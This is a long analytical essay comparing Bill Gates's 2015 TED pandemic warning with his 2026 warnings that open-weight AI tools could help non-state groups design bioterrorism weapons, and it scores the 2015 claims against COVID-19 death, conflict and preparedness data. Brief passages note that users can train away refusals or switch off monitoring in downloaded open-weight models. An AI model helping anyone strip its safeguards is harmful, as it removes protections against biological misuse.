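# Bill Gates's 2015 pandemic warning and what it says about his 2026 warning on AI and bioterrorism

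## What Gates warned of in 2015, in January 2026 and since

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on health in poor countries. In a paragraph of his annual letter of 9 January 2026, which Fortune (2026) quoted the same day, he recalls warning in a 2015 TED talk that the world "was not ready to handle a pandemic". He says there would have been "dramatically less" human suffering if the world had prepared properly for COVID-19, the disease that spread around the world from early 2020. He then warns that "a non-government group will use open source AI tools" for help in designing a "bioterrorism weapon", and he calls this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic".

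Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease agent or toxin, by a group or a single person, to cause harm or fear. Most AI models that people call open source are more precisely called open-weight models, because the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and a user with some skill can train away any refusals the developer built in.

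The paragraph naturally reads as an argument that Gates is probably right about bioterrorism because he was right about the pandemic, though he does not write that. Whether it follows depends on what exactly he was right about, and there are three kinds of claim to separate. A threat claim is about what kind of disaster is likely and how it would unfold. A readiness claim is that the world lacks the means to cope with it. A remedy claim is that particular preparations would greatly reduce the harm.

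In his letter, Gates summarizes his 2015 talk as a claim about readiness. His sentence about COVID-19 is a claim about remedies, and his sentence about AI is a claim about a threat. So the success he recalls differs in kind from his new warning, at least as he puts them in the letter. The talk itself included all three kinds of claim and was more specific than his one-line summary.

### The talk of March 2015

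Gates spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver in March 2015, while the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was dying down. Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015* records that he opened with a barrel like the one his family had kept in the basement when he was a child, full of canned food and water for use after a nuclear attack. He told the audience that the danger had since changed, and that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it was "most likely to be a highly infectious virus rather than a war".

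Gates's comparison was conditional. He said that if something killed ten million people, it was more likely to be a virus than a war, but he did not predict that a virus would do so or say by when. The reason he gave was that governments had spent a huge amount on nuclear deterrence and very little on stopping epidemics.

Gates cited Ebola as evidence of how little the world had prepared for an epidemic. The problem, he said, was that "we didn't have a system at all". No team of epidemiologists was ready to go and find out what the disease was and how far it had spread. Case reports came in on paper, were put online late and were full of errors. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, organised volunteers well, but thousands of workers still arrived far more slowly than they should have, and a large epidemic would need hundreds of thousands. Nobody was responsible for looking into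 treatments or diagnostic tests. The World Health Organization had money to monitor epidemics, but not to do these other things.

Even so, Ebola had killed only about 10,000 people, nearly all of them in three countries. Gates offered three explanations. Health workers had done heroic work in finding patients and preventing further infections. The virus does not travel through the air, and most people are too sick to leave their beds by the time they can pass it on. And it had not reached many urban areas, which he put down to "just luck". (Retellings sometimes have him crediting luck for the whole outcome. He credited it for the cities.)

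Gates then said that with a different virus, people might feel well enough while infectious to board a plane or go to a market. The source could be a natural epidemic, he said, "or it could be bio-terrorism", which was the talk's only direct reference to deliberate attack. He went straight on to a model in which an airborne virus like the 1918 influenza spread around the world very quickly and killed over 30 million people.

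Gates named no group, method or probability for bioterrorism, and the rest of his argument does not depend on the clause that mentions it. He perhaps alluded to the subject once more when he complained that the last "germ game" in the United States, a rehearsal for an outbreak, had taken place in 2001 and had gone badly. He was almost certainly thinking of Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the country.

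The remedy came last, and Gates took the armed forces as his model: full-time soldiers, reserves that can scale up, a NATO unit that can deploy fast, regular war games. Fortune (2015), covering the talk on 18 March, picked out this military analogy as the core of his plan. He asked for five things:

- strong health systems in poor countries, which would also spot outbreaks early
- a medical reserve corps of trained people ready to go
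- a pairing of those medical workers with the military, for speed, logistics and security
- simulations, the germ games, to find the holes
- much more research and development on vaccines and diagnostics

Gates had no exact budget for this, but he was sure the cost was modest compared with the potential harm. He cited a World Bank estimate that a worldwide flu epidemic would reduce global wealth by more than $3 trillion. He ended by saying, "If we start now, we can be ready for the next epidemic."

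Gates made the same case in print that month, in a column for *The New York Times* and in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, "The Next Epidemic — Lessons from Ebola". The talk is the version people remember and the one he cites in 2026.

### Engineered disease, 2017 to January 2026

Gates expanded on the clause two years after the talk, in a February 2017 speech to the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders. In the script, which his foundation published as *Munich Security Conference* (2017), the next epidemic "could originate on the computer screen of a terrorist" who uses genetic engineering to make a synthetic smallpox virus or a highly contagious and deadly flu. On stage, according to the transcript *Munich Health Security Conference* (2017), he said the next epidemic "has a good chance of originating" there. Shen (2017) reported the spoken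 wording the following day.

Gates also made other phrases stronger on stage. In the script, epidemiologists say that a fast-moving airborne pathogen "could" kill more than 30 million people in under a year, and that there is a reasonable probability of such an outbreak in the next 10 to 15 years. On stage, Gates said "would" instead of "could", though he replaced the 10 to 15 years with the vaguer "the years ahead". He also added a passage that is not in the script, telling the audience that only a nation state used to have the sophistication for bioterrorism, but that "with the new biology" it was now within the capability of non-state actors.

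The computer screen stood for genetic engineering, and AI had no part in this. Gates's remedies were much the same as in 2015, starting with faster vaccines, because, as he wrote in the script, most of what protects people against a natural pandemic also protects them against an intentional attack. It therefore hardly mattered for preparation which would come first, and he did not need to rank them.

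Gates's book *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* came out in 2022, after COVID-19 and some months before ChatGPT. When he turned to AI the next year, his tone was mild. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, reported that Gates was "scared" of the technology falling into the wrong hands but opposed a pause because of what "bad guys" could do with AI. That July, Gates published an essay calling the risks of AI "real but manageable". Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quoted him as saying that the future of AI is "not as grim as some people think". These remarks were about AI as a whole, so it would be a stretch to read them as a considered estimate of the biological risk that he later retracted.

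Before the January letter, Gates still grouped natural and deliberate outbreaks together. In an interview with Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, he included "bioterrorism slash pandemic" in a list of things that young people should find very scary, according to Business Insider's *Bill Gates Says Younger Generations Should Be Worried*. The letter instead separates the two, ranks bioterrorism as the greater risk, and adds AI as a tool that terrorists could use.

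### What Gates has said since

The January sentence is short, but Gates said much more later in the year. On 26 August he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), and gave several interviews alongside it. He gave more interviews in late September and published an open letter to Congress on 4 December.

His reasons for speaking up in August had little to do with biology. Weise reported in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* that recent AI had far surpassed Gates's expectations, and that its skill at writing software, the subject he knows best, shocked him most. Gates also objected that AI companies had once named milestones, including recipes for bioweapons, as reasons for more caution and were now ignoring them. Both are reasons to expect AI to be capable at many things, including biology, but neither shows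 what a terrorist can do in a laboratory.

In January, Gates described a current risk that a group "will use" AI for bioterrorism. His August essay was, if anything, more cautious. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that AI "will also make it easier to design a deadly new disease", alongside its benefits for drugs and vaccines. He went further with reporters that week. He told Axios that biology was among the risks "flashing either yellow or red" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). He listed five danger points to GeekWire, starting with AI making it easier to build a bioweapon, and said, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds".

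A month later, Gates described the crossing as complete. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 29 September that he had told the journalist Ezra Klein "we crossed the bio threshold early this year". That would put the crossing at about the time of the January letter or soon after, yet in August he had described it as unfinished. He may have learned something in between, or he may simply speak more strongly than he writes, as he did in Munich. The December letter fits the second explanation, since it again says that AI could enable a "large-scale bioterrorism attack", a phrase that both *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) and Estadão's *IAs podem fazer 'ataque bioterrorista em larga escala', diz Bill Gates* took from it.

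In his 2015 talk and his Munich speech, Gates gave a figure of 30 million deaths. His January 2026 warning described the risk only as "greater", without a number. By late August he was putting the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reported. In September he told Klein that the ability "to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" already "exists today". *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes this alongside his view that AI could help to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox".

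Gates gave his most famous number on the NBC programme *Meet the Press*, where he said that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", about one person in eight. He was talking about people with ill intent using the latest AI tools, and he did not tie the figure to biology in the excerpts that Scribner (2026) reproduced in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*. His number for bioterrorism is hundreds of millions. By November he was warning more vaguely of a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. Ginzburg (2026), writing for the Israeli site ynet, reported that warning and Gates's view that open models make the danger greater.

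The tool Gates warned about changed from genetic engineering in 2017 to "open source AI tools" in January 2026 and "the latest AI tools" in September. The last change affects which evidence supports his warning. Many of the latest models are closed, meaning that the company runs them on its own computers, where it can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and cut off customers. An experiment showing that a closed model helps people with dangerous biology would support what Gates said in September, but it would apply to his January statement only if an open-weight model could help as much, or soon would.

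Gates still makes the point about openness. He told Klein that anyone can take an open-source model and switch off its monitoring, Constantin reported. Among other requests in December, he asked Congress to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, according to Fried (2026) in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*.

The **actor** has changed least. In Munich, Gates spoke of a lone terrorist and "non-nation state actors", much like the "non-government group" of January, the "few people with access to advanced AI" whom Weise described in August and the "bad actors" of the December letter. His contrast with governments has hardly changed either. In September he said that designing a new pathogen used to be a power of nation states and that small groups now had it. He had said much the same in Munich nine years earlier,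 but attributed the change to "the new biology" rather than AI.

The repetition counts less against Gates if he meant different things in 2017 and 2026, as he may have. In Munich his examples were a synthetic copy of smallpox, a known virus, and a deadlier flu, whereas in 2026 he was talking about designing something new and worse. But if small groups already had the capability in 2017, AI has added less than his recent wording suggests, and if they did not, he announced it too early. No terrorist caused a pandemic in the years between. This doesn't show that none could have, because many people never do the harm they could, but it does show that a warning like this can go untested for years.

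### Which sentence to judge

Many versions of Gates's warning are in circulation, and the usual mistake is to judge a later, stronger one as if it were the sentence in his January annual letter. Someone checking the letter may see a headline about a billion deaths, look for proof that AI can kill a billion people, find none, and conclude that the letter was wrong. A reader who has seen good evidence of what the newest closed models can do may just as easily make the opposite error and count the letter as proved.

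The September statements also make a different kind of claim from the January one. In January Gates compared the risk of an attack with that of a natural pandemic, and that comparison depends on how likely anyone is to try as well as on what the tools can do. In September he described a capability. AI might be able to help someone kill hundreds of millions, yet a natural pandemic might remain the greater risk if no competent group wants to use AI this way. And even if AI is well short of that capability, the January claim could still be true, because a smaller attack might be likely enough to outweigh the natural danger.

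A version of the warning that includes a death toll, a multiple such as 50, a claim that someone has crossed a threshold, or a reference to AI tools in general is not from the January paragraph. Headlines and opening lines call for extra caution. Shen began by describing an engineered virus as a "greater threat" than nuclear war, while in the Munich script Gates placed pandemics "right up there with nuclear war and climate change". Scribner wrote that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, though the same article quotes him saying that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%". The later statements are still the better guide to what Gates thinks now, but they need more evidence than the January sentence does.

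In the January sentence, Gates does not say whether a "greater risk" is a likelier event or one with a higher expected number of deaths, and he gives no period for the comparison. He also writes only of designing a weapon, which is an early step toward an attack. An event could settle the 2015 comparison, because it had a threshold of ten million deaths and a rough horizon of a few decades. An attack would be strong evidence for the January claim, but a year without one would be only weak evidence against it. Gates makes no claim in the paragraph about readiness for AI-assisted attacks or remedies for them, so the table has no row for either.

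| Statement | Kind of claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: if anything kills over 10 million people in the next few decades, it will most likely be a virus and not a war | Threat | A virus passes 10 million deaths before any war does | A war gets there first; decades with neither would leave the claim untested |
| 2015: the world has no system for stopping an epidemic | Readiness | A fast-spreading virus arrives and countries have to improvise staff, tests and supplies | Standing teams and tests contain such a virus early |
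| 2015: five affordable preparations would make the world ready | Remedy | Places that had made them lose far fewer people to the same virus than similar places that had not | Prepared and unprepared places fare about equally badly |
| January 2026: proper preparation would have made the suffering from COVID-19 dramatically less | Remedy | The same comparison, made for COVID-19 alone | The same comparison shows little or no difference |
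| January 2026: a non-government group designing a bioterrorism weapon with open AI tools is a greater risk than a natural pandemic | Threat | Such a group makes real progress on a weapon with an open-weight model, even if police stop it before a release | Good trials find that open-weight models add little to what such groups could do anyway; many years pass with capable open models and no serious attempt |

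## Checking the 2015 talk's account of the threat against COVID-19

Gates's main claim about the threat, that a virus was more likely than a war to kill ten million people, came true about six years later. The rest of his account was mostly right about direction but wrong about size. COVID-19 killed fewer people than the pandemic he modelled and cost far more than the estimate he cited. His most quoted line, about infected people boarding planes, was so vague that almost nothing could have disproved it.

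### Ten million deaths

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths between 2020 and 2023, according to the World Health Organization's annual *World health statistics 2026* (2026). That is below Gates's threshold of ten million. The same publication estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over those four years, more than twice the threshold. Whether COVID-19 reached that threshold therefore depends on which figure better measures how many people the pandemic killed.

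A death enters the reported COVID-19 count only if someone identifies the disease and reports the death. Health systems generally list COVID-19 as a cause of death only after a positive test, and some countries counted only people who died in hospital. As testing stopped, the gap between excess and reported deaths widened, from nearly one additional excess death for each reported death in 2020 to about nine by 2023.

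Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected had there been no pandemic:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the pandemic

This method doesn't require anyone to know why a particular person died. But nobody can observe how many people would have died without the pandemic, so researchers have to project that number from earlier years. A plain average of the previous five years is a poor guide, because a growing and ageing population has more deaths each year anyway. Our World in Data stopped using such an average for this reason, according to its *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*.

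Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) published the standard WHO estimate for the first two years in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. For most countries, they fitted a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern to deaths from 2015 to 2019, then extended both into 2020 and 2021. The choice of trend can change the estimate a lot. They first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany but judged this too high. They then removed an adjustment to the older data, replaced a flexible curve with a straight line, and got 122,000.

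A bigger problem is that many countries do not count all their dead. Only 100 countries had monthly national figures for the whole period, including 51 of the 53 in WHO's European region and 6 of the 47 in its African region. Where there were no figures, Msemburi and colleagues predicted deaths from other information, such as the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the strictness of lockdowns, and past rates of heart disease and diabetes. For India, they scaled up records from 17 of its 36 states and territories and estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million.

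Their world total for 2020 and 2021 was 14.83 million excess deaths, against 5.42 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022) produced the main rival estimate, 18.2 million, in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. They combined six ways of projecting expected deaths, giving more weight to those that best predicted data held back as a test. The Gates Foundation helped fund this work, so a sceptic might want an estimate from another source. *The Economist*'s own model gave 18.0 million, with a much wider range.

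Wang and colleagues intended their estimates to feed into the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project to measure what people die of. The study's own figures, published in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, were lower, at 5.89 million for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, which closed most of the gap with WHO's number.

| Source | Years | What it counts | Deaths (millions) | 95% range |
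|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' reports, as given by WHO | 2020–23 | Reported COVID-19 deaths | 7.0 | – |
| Msemburi and colleagues | 2020–21 | Excess deaths | 14.83 | 13.23–16.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2020–21 | Excess deaths | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| *The Economist* | 2020–21 | Excess deaths | 18.0 | 12.9–21.0 |
| Global Burden of Disease, later figures | 2020–21 | Excess deaths | 15.9 | by year only |
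| WHO, 2026 | 2020–23 | Excess deaths | 22.1 | none given |

The lowest number in any of these ranges is 12.9 million, well above ten million. The models' estimates differ by millions of deaths, and *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* attributes much of the difference to Africa, where South Africa was the only country south of the Sahara to supply national data. But Msemburi and colleagues note that most of their total comes from places with observed deaths.

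A better objection is that Gates spoke of a virus killing people, while excess deaths include those who died because a hospital was full or a clinic had closed. The direct toll would fall below ten million only if indirect deaths made up about a third of the 14.83 million, or more than half of the 22.1 million. Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept infections low for long periods and had few excess deaths, which suggests that in many countries the virus itself caused most of the excess deaths. But Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) quotes WHO attributing the rise in 2021 partly to "a high proportion of indirect deaths" from strained health care.

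The Global Burden of Disease study has since estimated the direct deaths separately. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* puts them at 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023, with a range of 17.2 to 18.7 million. This is also a modelled number, but the true figure would have to be more than 40% lower to fall below ten million. COVID-19 very probably killed more than ten million people, and the total passed that mark during 2021.

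### A virus and not a war

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden uses news reports and other sources to count people killed in fighting and in attacks on civilians. It counted just under 119,000 deaths in 2015 (Allansson, Melander and Themnér, *Organized violence, 1989–2016*, 2017). The yearly total fell to almost 90,000 in 2017 (Pettersson and Eck, *Organized violence, 1989–2017*, 2018) and almost 76,000 in 2018 (Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg, *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements*). It had risen to 237,000 by 2022 (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states*, 2023) and was about 244,600 in 2025 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026).

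These counts, with those for 2016, 2021 and 2024, add up to about 1.15 million deaths. The three remaining years (2019, 2020 and 2023) probably bring the total since the talk to around 1.5 million. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), which uses the same data, puts all deaths in armed conflict from 1989 to 2025 at 4.2 million, still less than half of Gates's threshold.

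Comparing these totals with excess deaths understates the relative toll of war, though. The Uppsala figures leave out people who die of hunger and disease caused by a war, while the COVID-19 figures include the pandemic's indirect deaths. In 2008 the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative on armed violence, suggested four indirect deaths for every direct one as a reasonable average for recent conflicts. That ratio is rough and varies enormously from war to war. Applying it here would raise the total since 2015 to about 7.5 million, much closer to ten million than the raw count.

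But that total covers every conflict in the world, and Gates said "a war". The deadliest single conflicts since his talk have far lower tolls. Our World in Data gives 420,000 deaths for Syria, 390,000 for Ethiopia and 370,000 for Ukraine, counting from 1989. Five times the largest of these is about two million.

Gates was right about this by a wide margin. His "next few decades" are far from over, though, and a war could still kill more than ten million people. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. A war that deadly in the 2030s would not change the fact that a virus passed ten million deaths first, but it would make the odds he gave in 2015 look less lopsided. One outcome can't show whether he was right to call a virus "most likely".

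### People who feel well enough to board a plane

Gates warned in 2015 of a virus that lets people "feel well enough while they're infectious" to get on a plane or go to a market, and the virus that causes COVID-19 fit that description.

*Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He, Lau and colleagues, 2020) studied 77 pairs of people in which one had infected the other. It used the dates when each person fell ill to estimate that 44% of the infections happened before the first person had symptoms. *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson and colleagues, 2021) also included transmission from people who never develop symptoms. It assumed that they make up 30% of infected people and are three-quarters as infectious as the rest. Under those assumptions, 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms at the time, including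 35% from people who later developed symptoms and 24% from people who never did.

Both numbers depend on when infectiousness peaks, which is hard to measure from outbreaks. A trial that deliberately infected volunteers, reported by Zhou and colleagues (2023) in *Viral emissions into the air and environment after SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, pointed to much less early spread. Among the 18 people who caught the virus, only 7% of the virus they emitted came before their first reported symptom. The volunteers were young and healthy, and they reported even slight symptoms promptly, so the trial may understate how long people in ordinary life go on thinking they are fine. Gates's sentence holds either way, because someone with a scratchy throat can still feel well enough to fly.

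The line fits the facts, but it is too vague to count as a successful prediction. The World Economic Forum's *This is what Bill Gates had to say about epidemics*, an article from March 2020, quoted it and called the words "chilling" to recall while much of the world was staying at home. People often make this mistake when they score old warnings, because they read a vague line generously once they know the outcome.

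On a loose reading, Gates's line is a remarkable prediction. He described a disease that travellers would carry around the world before they knew they had it, and one arrived five years later. The talk mentions a market only as a place where an infected person might go, so it does not hint at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped.

Under strict scoring, the line gets no credit as a forecast, because Gates said only that "you can have" such a virus, which was already true. People with influenza can infect others about a day before they feel ill, and the 2009 influenza pandemic had spread around the world by plane six years before he spoke. His sentence would have been just as true if no pandemic had followed. He deserves credit for explaining well why Ebola was a poor guide to the next epidemic, but that reflects his understanding of epidemics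 in 2015 rather than a prediction of the 2020 pandemic.

Testing the line against a different outcome exposes the mistake. If 2020 had brought a new influenza, or nothing at all, nobody would have had to withdraw the sentence about planes. But a nuclear war that year would have counted heavily against the claim about ten million deaths.

### Thirty million deaths and three trillion dollars

COVID-19 spread around the world "very, very quickly", as the 1918-type virus in Gates's model did. Doctors in Wuhan recorded the first cases in December 2019, and WHO declared a pandemic in March 2020.

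The talk's modelled toll of 30 million deaths was too high for COVID-19 but of the right order of magnitude. WHO's figure of 22.1 million is about three-quarters of that, and it accumulated over four years. According to Our World in Data, *The Economist*'s model puts excess deaths at two to four times the confirmed number, which would mean 14 to 28 million if applied to the 7.0 million reported.

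It's debatable whether this counts as an error. Gates presented a scenario to show what a bad pandemic could do, and did not say that the next one would be that bad. He also did not say what measures the model assumed. Countries responded to COVID-19 with lockdowns and then vaccines, and without them the toll might have been closer to the one in his scenario.

Gates's scenario was mild compared with the 1918 influenza pandemic it was named after. That pandemic killed about 1.0% of the world's people, which Msemburi and colleagues calculate would be 75 million deaths in the 2020 population. They estimate excess deaths during COVID-19 at 0.06% of the world's population in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021. The two-year total is about a fifth of the 1918 rate, but well above the rates for the influenza pandemics of 1957 (0.04%), 1968 (0.03%) and 2009 (0.005%).

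The timing also differed. The talk suggests a single fast sweep, but COVID-19 killed 4.47 million people in its first year and 10.36 million in its second. A catastrophic wave in India accounts for much of the increase, and more dangerous variants such as Delta reached large populations before vaccines did.

Just before showing the model, Gates also said that some things could make an epidemic "literally" a thousand times worse than Ebola. This claim gets less attention than the 30 million figure but is easier to check. The West African Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, according to the World Economic Forum. COVID-19's reported deaths are about 640 times that number, and its excess deaths are about 2,000 times. COVID-19 therefore fell short of Gates's comparison by reported deaths but exceeded it by excess deaths, as it did with his ten million figure. But here too Gates was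 describing a possibility, so the result counts for less.

The World Bank estimate Gates cited in the talk, $3 trillion, was far too low. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, compared with its pre-pandemic forecasts, which is more than four times as much.

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The World Bank's figure was for a severe influenza and roughly one year of lost output, while the IMF added up five years. It is fairer to compare the World Bank's figure with 2020 alone, when the IMF had expected the world economy to grow by a little over 3% and it shrank by about 3%. On an economy of some $87 trillion, that shortfall is more than $5 trillion, well above the World Bank's number. A virus that killed far fewer people than the one in Gates's model therefore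 cost considerably more than he told his audience to expect. Gates chose the World Bank's estimate to argue that preparing would be cheap by comparison, and the higher real cost strengthens that argument.

### What the talk left open

Gates gave neither a firm date nor a probability, so his talk would be no more wrong if COVID-19 had still not arrived. The five-year gap was not part of his prediction, although people often praise him for predicting the pandemic five years ahead.

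His model also used the wrong kind of virus. COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, while both figures he gave for a future pandemic, 30 million deaths and $3 trillion, referred to influenza. The difference matters little for his main claim, which was only about "a highly infectious virus", but more for predicting who would die. The 1918 influenza was notorious for killing young adults, while COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 were most numerous among people aged 70 to 74, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. Listeners could not have learned from the talk that care homes would be among the most dangerous places.

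Gates named nature and bioterrorism as possible sources of a virus, but not a laboratory accident, which is now one of the two main explanations for COVID-19. The other is that the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at the Huanan market.

Official inquiries disagree about which is right. In June 2025 an expert group convened by WHO concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of work and safety at laboratories in Wuhan.

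Some government agencies lean towards a laboratory origin. The CIA said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though with low confidence. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had already reached similar conclusions, while four other American agencies and the National Intelligence Council had favoured natural exposure, also with low confidence. In March 2025 German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had judged a laboratory origin 80 to 95% likely in 2020. The next month the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as established. None of these bodies has published evidence that settles the matter, and the records most likely to do so are in China.

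If the virus came from animals, its origin was natural, which is one of the two sources Gates named. If it escaped from a laboratory, the largest pandemic in a century had a cause he left out, and a system built to watch only for natural outbreaks and terrorists would not have monitored that source. Gates said the source "could be" one or the other and did not claim that the list was complete, so the omission makes his account incomplete but not false.

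Hardly anyone involved in these inquiries thinks that COVID-19 was an attack. Despite their disagreements, the American agencies stated in 2023 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. The pandemic therefore tested what Gates said about contagious viruses but not his clause about bioterrorism, which is the part of the talk closest to his 2026 warning.

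## Checking whether the preparation he asked for would have reduced the harm

Gates was right in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic. His January 2026 claim that his five preparations would have made the suffering "dramatically less" is much less certain. The case is strongest for vaccine research, because a faster vaccine might have saved from about one million to more than eight million lives. There is little evidence for the other four, partly because governments never carried them out on the scale he wanted.

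### What governments had built by the end of 2019

By 2019 the world had more of a system for responding to epidemics than Gates had described in 2015. After heavy criticism of its work on Ebola, WHO set up a Health Emergencies Programme in 2016 to run responses in the field as well as monitor outbreaks. The programme's hardest test before COVID-19 was an Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people during an armed conflict. About 2,300 people died, but the virus barely spread across the border. The world had clearly become better at responding to Ebola, but progress on Gates's five requests was more uneven.

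His first request was for strong health systems in poor countries. WHO began offering countries a voluntary check by outside experts, the Joint External Evaluation. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports that 100 countries had gone through one by April 2021. These evaluations identify gaps but don't fund the work of closing them. The African Union opened its own disease control agency, Africa CDC, in 2017, and it helped countries start testing for COVID-19. In early February 2020 only laboratories in Senegal and South Africa could test for the new virus, and within about two months more than 40 African countries could. But Gates also wanted these health systems to detect outbreaks early, and better clinics in poor countries would not have caught COVID-19 sooner, because it first appeared in a large Chinese city with modern hospitals.

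Hardly anyone built the medical reserve corps. WHO kept a list of emergency medical teams that met its standards, and the European Union and Britain each set up deployable groups in 2016, but these were small compared with the hundreds of thousands of workers Gates had talked about. The idea also had a flaw that had not shown up during the Ebola epidemic. A reserve works by moving staff from places without the disease to places with it, and by late March 2020 few places were free of COVID-19. Gates evidently thought the job was still undone, because in 2022 he proposed a standing global team of about 3,000 people.

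Armies had helped fight Ebola before Gates spoke, but few permanent arrangements followed, and in 2020 governments improvised with soldiers again. The soldiers were good at logistics. A US Army general ran the supply side of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, and British troops helped run test sites. The military was less useful as a substitute for hospitals. The navy ship *Comfort*, which docked in New York at the height of the first wave, treated fewer than 200 patients.

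### The germ games

Governments did hold simulations, and had never really stopped. According to Rev's transcript, Gates told his audience that the United States had last held a germ game in 2001, which was wrong. Federal officials rehearsed a plague attack on Chicago in 2003 and another on New Jersey in 2005. Former heads of government and ministers also met in Washington in January 2005 to play through a smallpox attack.

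More pandemic exercises followed the talk. In 2016, Britain ran Exercise Alice, on a coronavirus, and Exercise Cygnus, on pandemic influenza. The US health department spent much of 2019 on Crimson Contagion, an exercise that imagined a new influenza from China killing 586,000 Americans. In October 2019 the Gates Foundation co-hosted an exercise on an imaginary coronavirus pandemic, and its partners at the World Economic Forum concluded that the world was "woefully unprepared".

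So this request was largely met, and the exercises exposed many of the weaknesses that later mattered. Cygnus showed that social care would not cope. Many of its recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. In October 2026 the public inquiry concluded that social care had been an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*).

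South Korea benefited more from its exercise. Reuters reported in March 2020 that disease experts there had met the previous December to work through a scenario in which a family comes home from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to test for a coronavirus nobody had seen before, and used the method weeks later. South Korea had also changed its laws after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in 2015, so that regulators could approve new tests quickly. It reported fewer than 6,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, in a population of about 52 million. South Korea is only one country, and it had other advantages, such as a public used to wearing masks. But the contrast with Cygnus suggests that how much an exercise helps depends largely on what people do afterwards.

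### Vaccines, tests and two technical tips

The fifth request, for research, had led to the most progress by 2020. In January 2017 Germany, Japan, Norway, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation put $460 million into the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund for vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. MERS was one of its first targets, and it backed work at Oxford on a MERS vaccine built in much the same way as the COVID-19 vaccine that Oxford later developed with AstraZeneca. On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including Moderna's.

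CEPI deserves only part of the credit. The messenger RNA vaccines of Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech, which carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, relied on decades of earlier research, much of it publicly funded. CEPI also had not finished any coronavirus vaccine. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, written in the spring of 2020, reports that there was still no safe and reliable vaccine for SARS, which had appeared in 2002, or for MERS.

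Still, Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* counts COVID-19 vaccines among the pandemic's success stories. It says vaccines can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial was authorised in Britain 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Gates was right about vaccines when he said in the talk that advances in biology should "dramatically change the turnaround time" for drugs and vaccines.

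Diagnostics went worse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, which delayed testing by weeks. Britain had a good test early but could not use it on a large scale.

Gates also made two specific suggestions in the talk, and neither did well. The first was that doctors could have treated Ebola patients with plasma from survivors' blood, "but that was never tried". A trial had started in Guinea the month before the talk. Of the 84 patients it treated, 31% died, against 38% of an earlier comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

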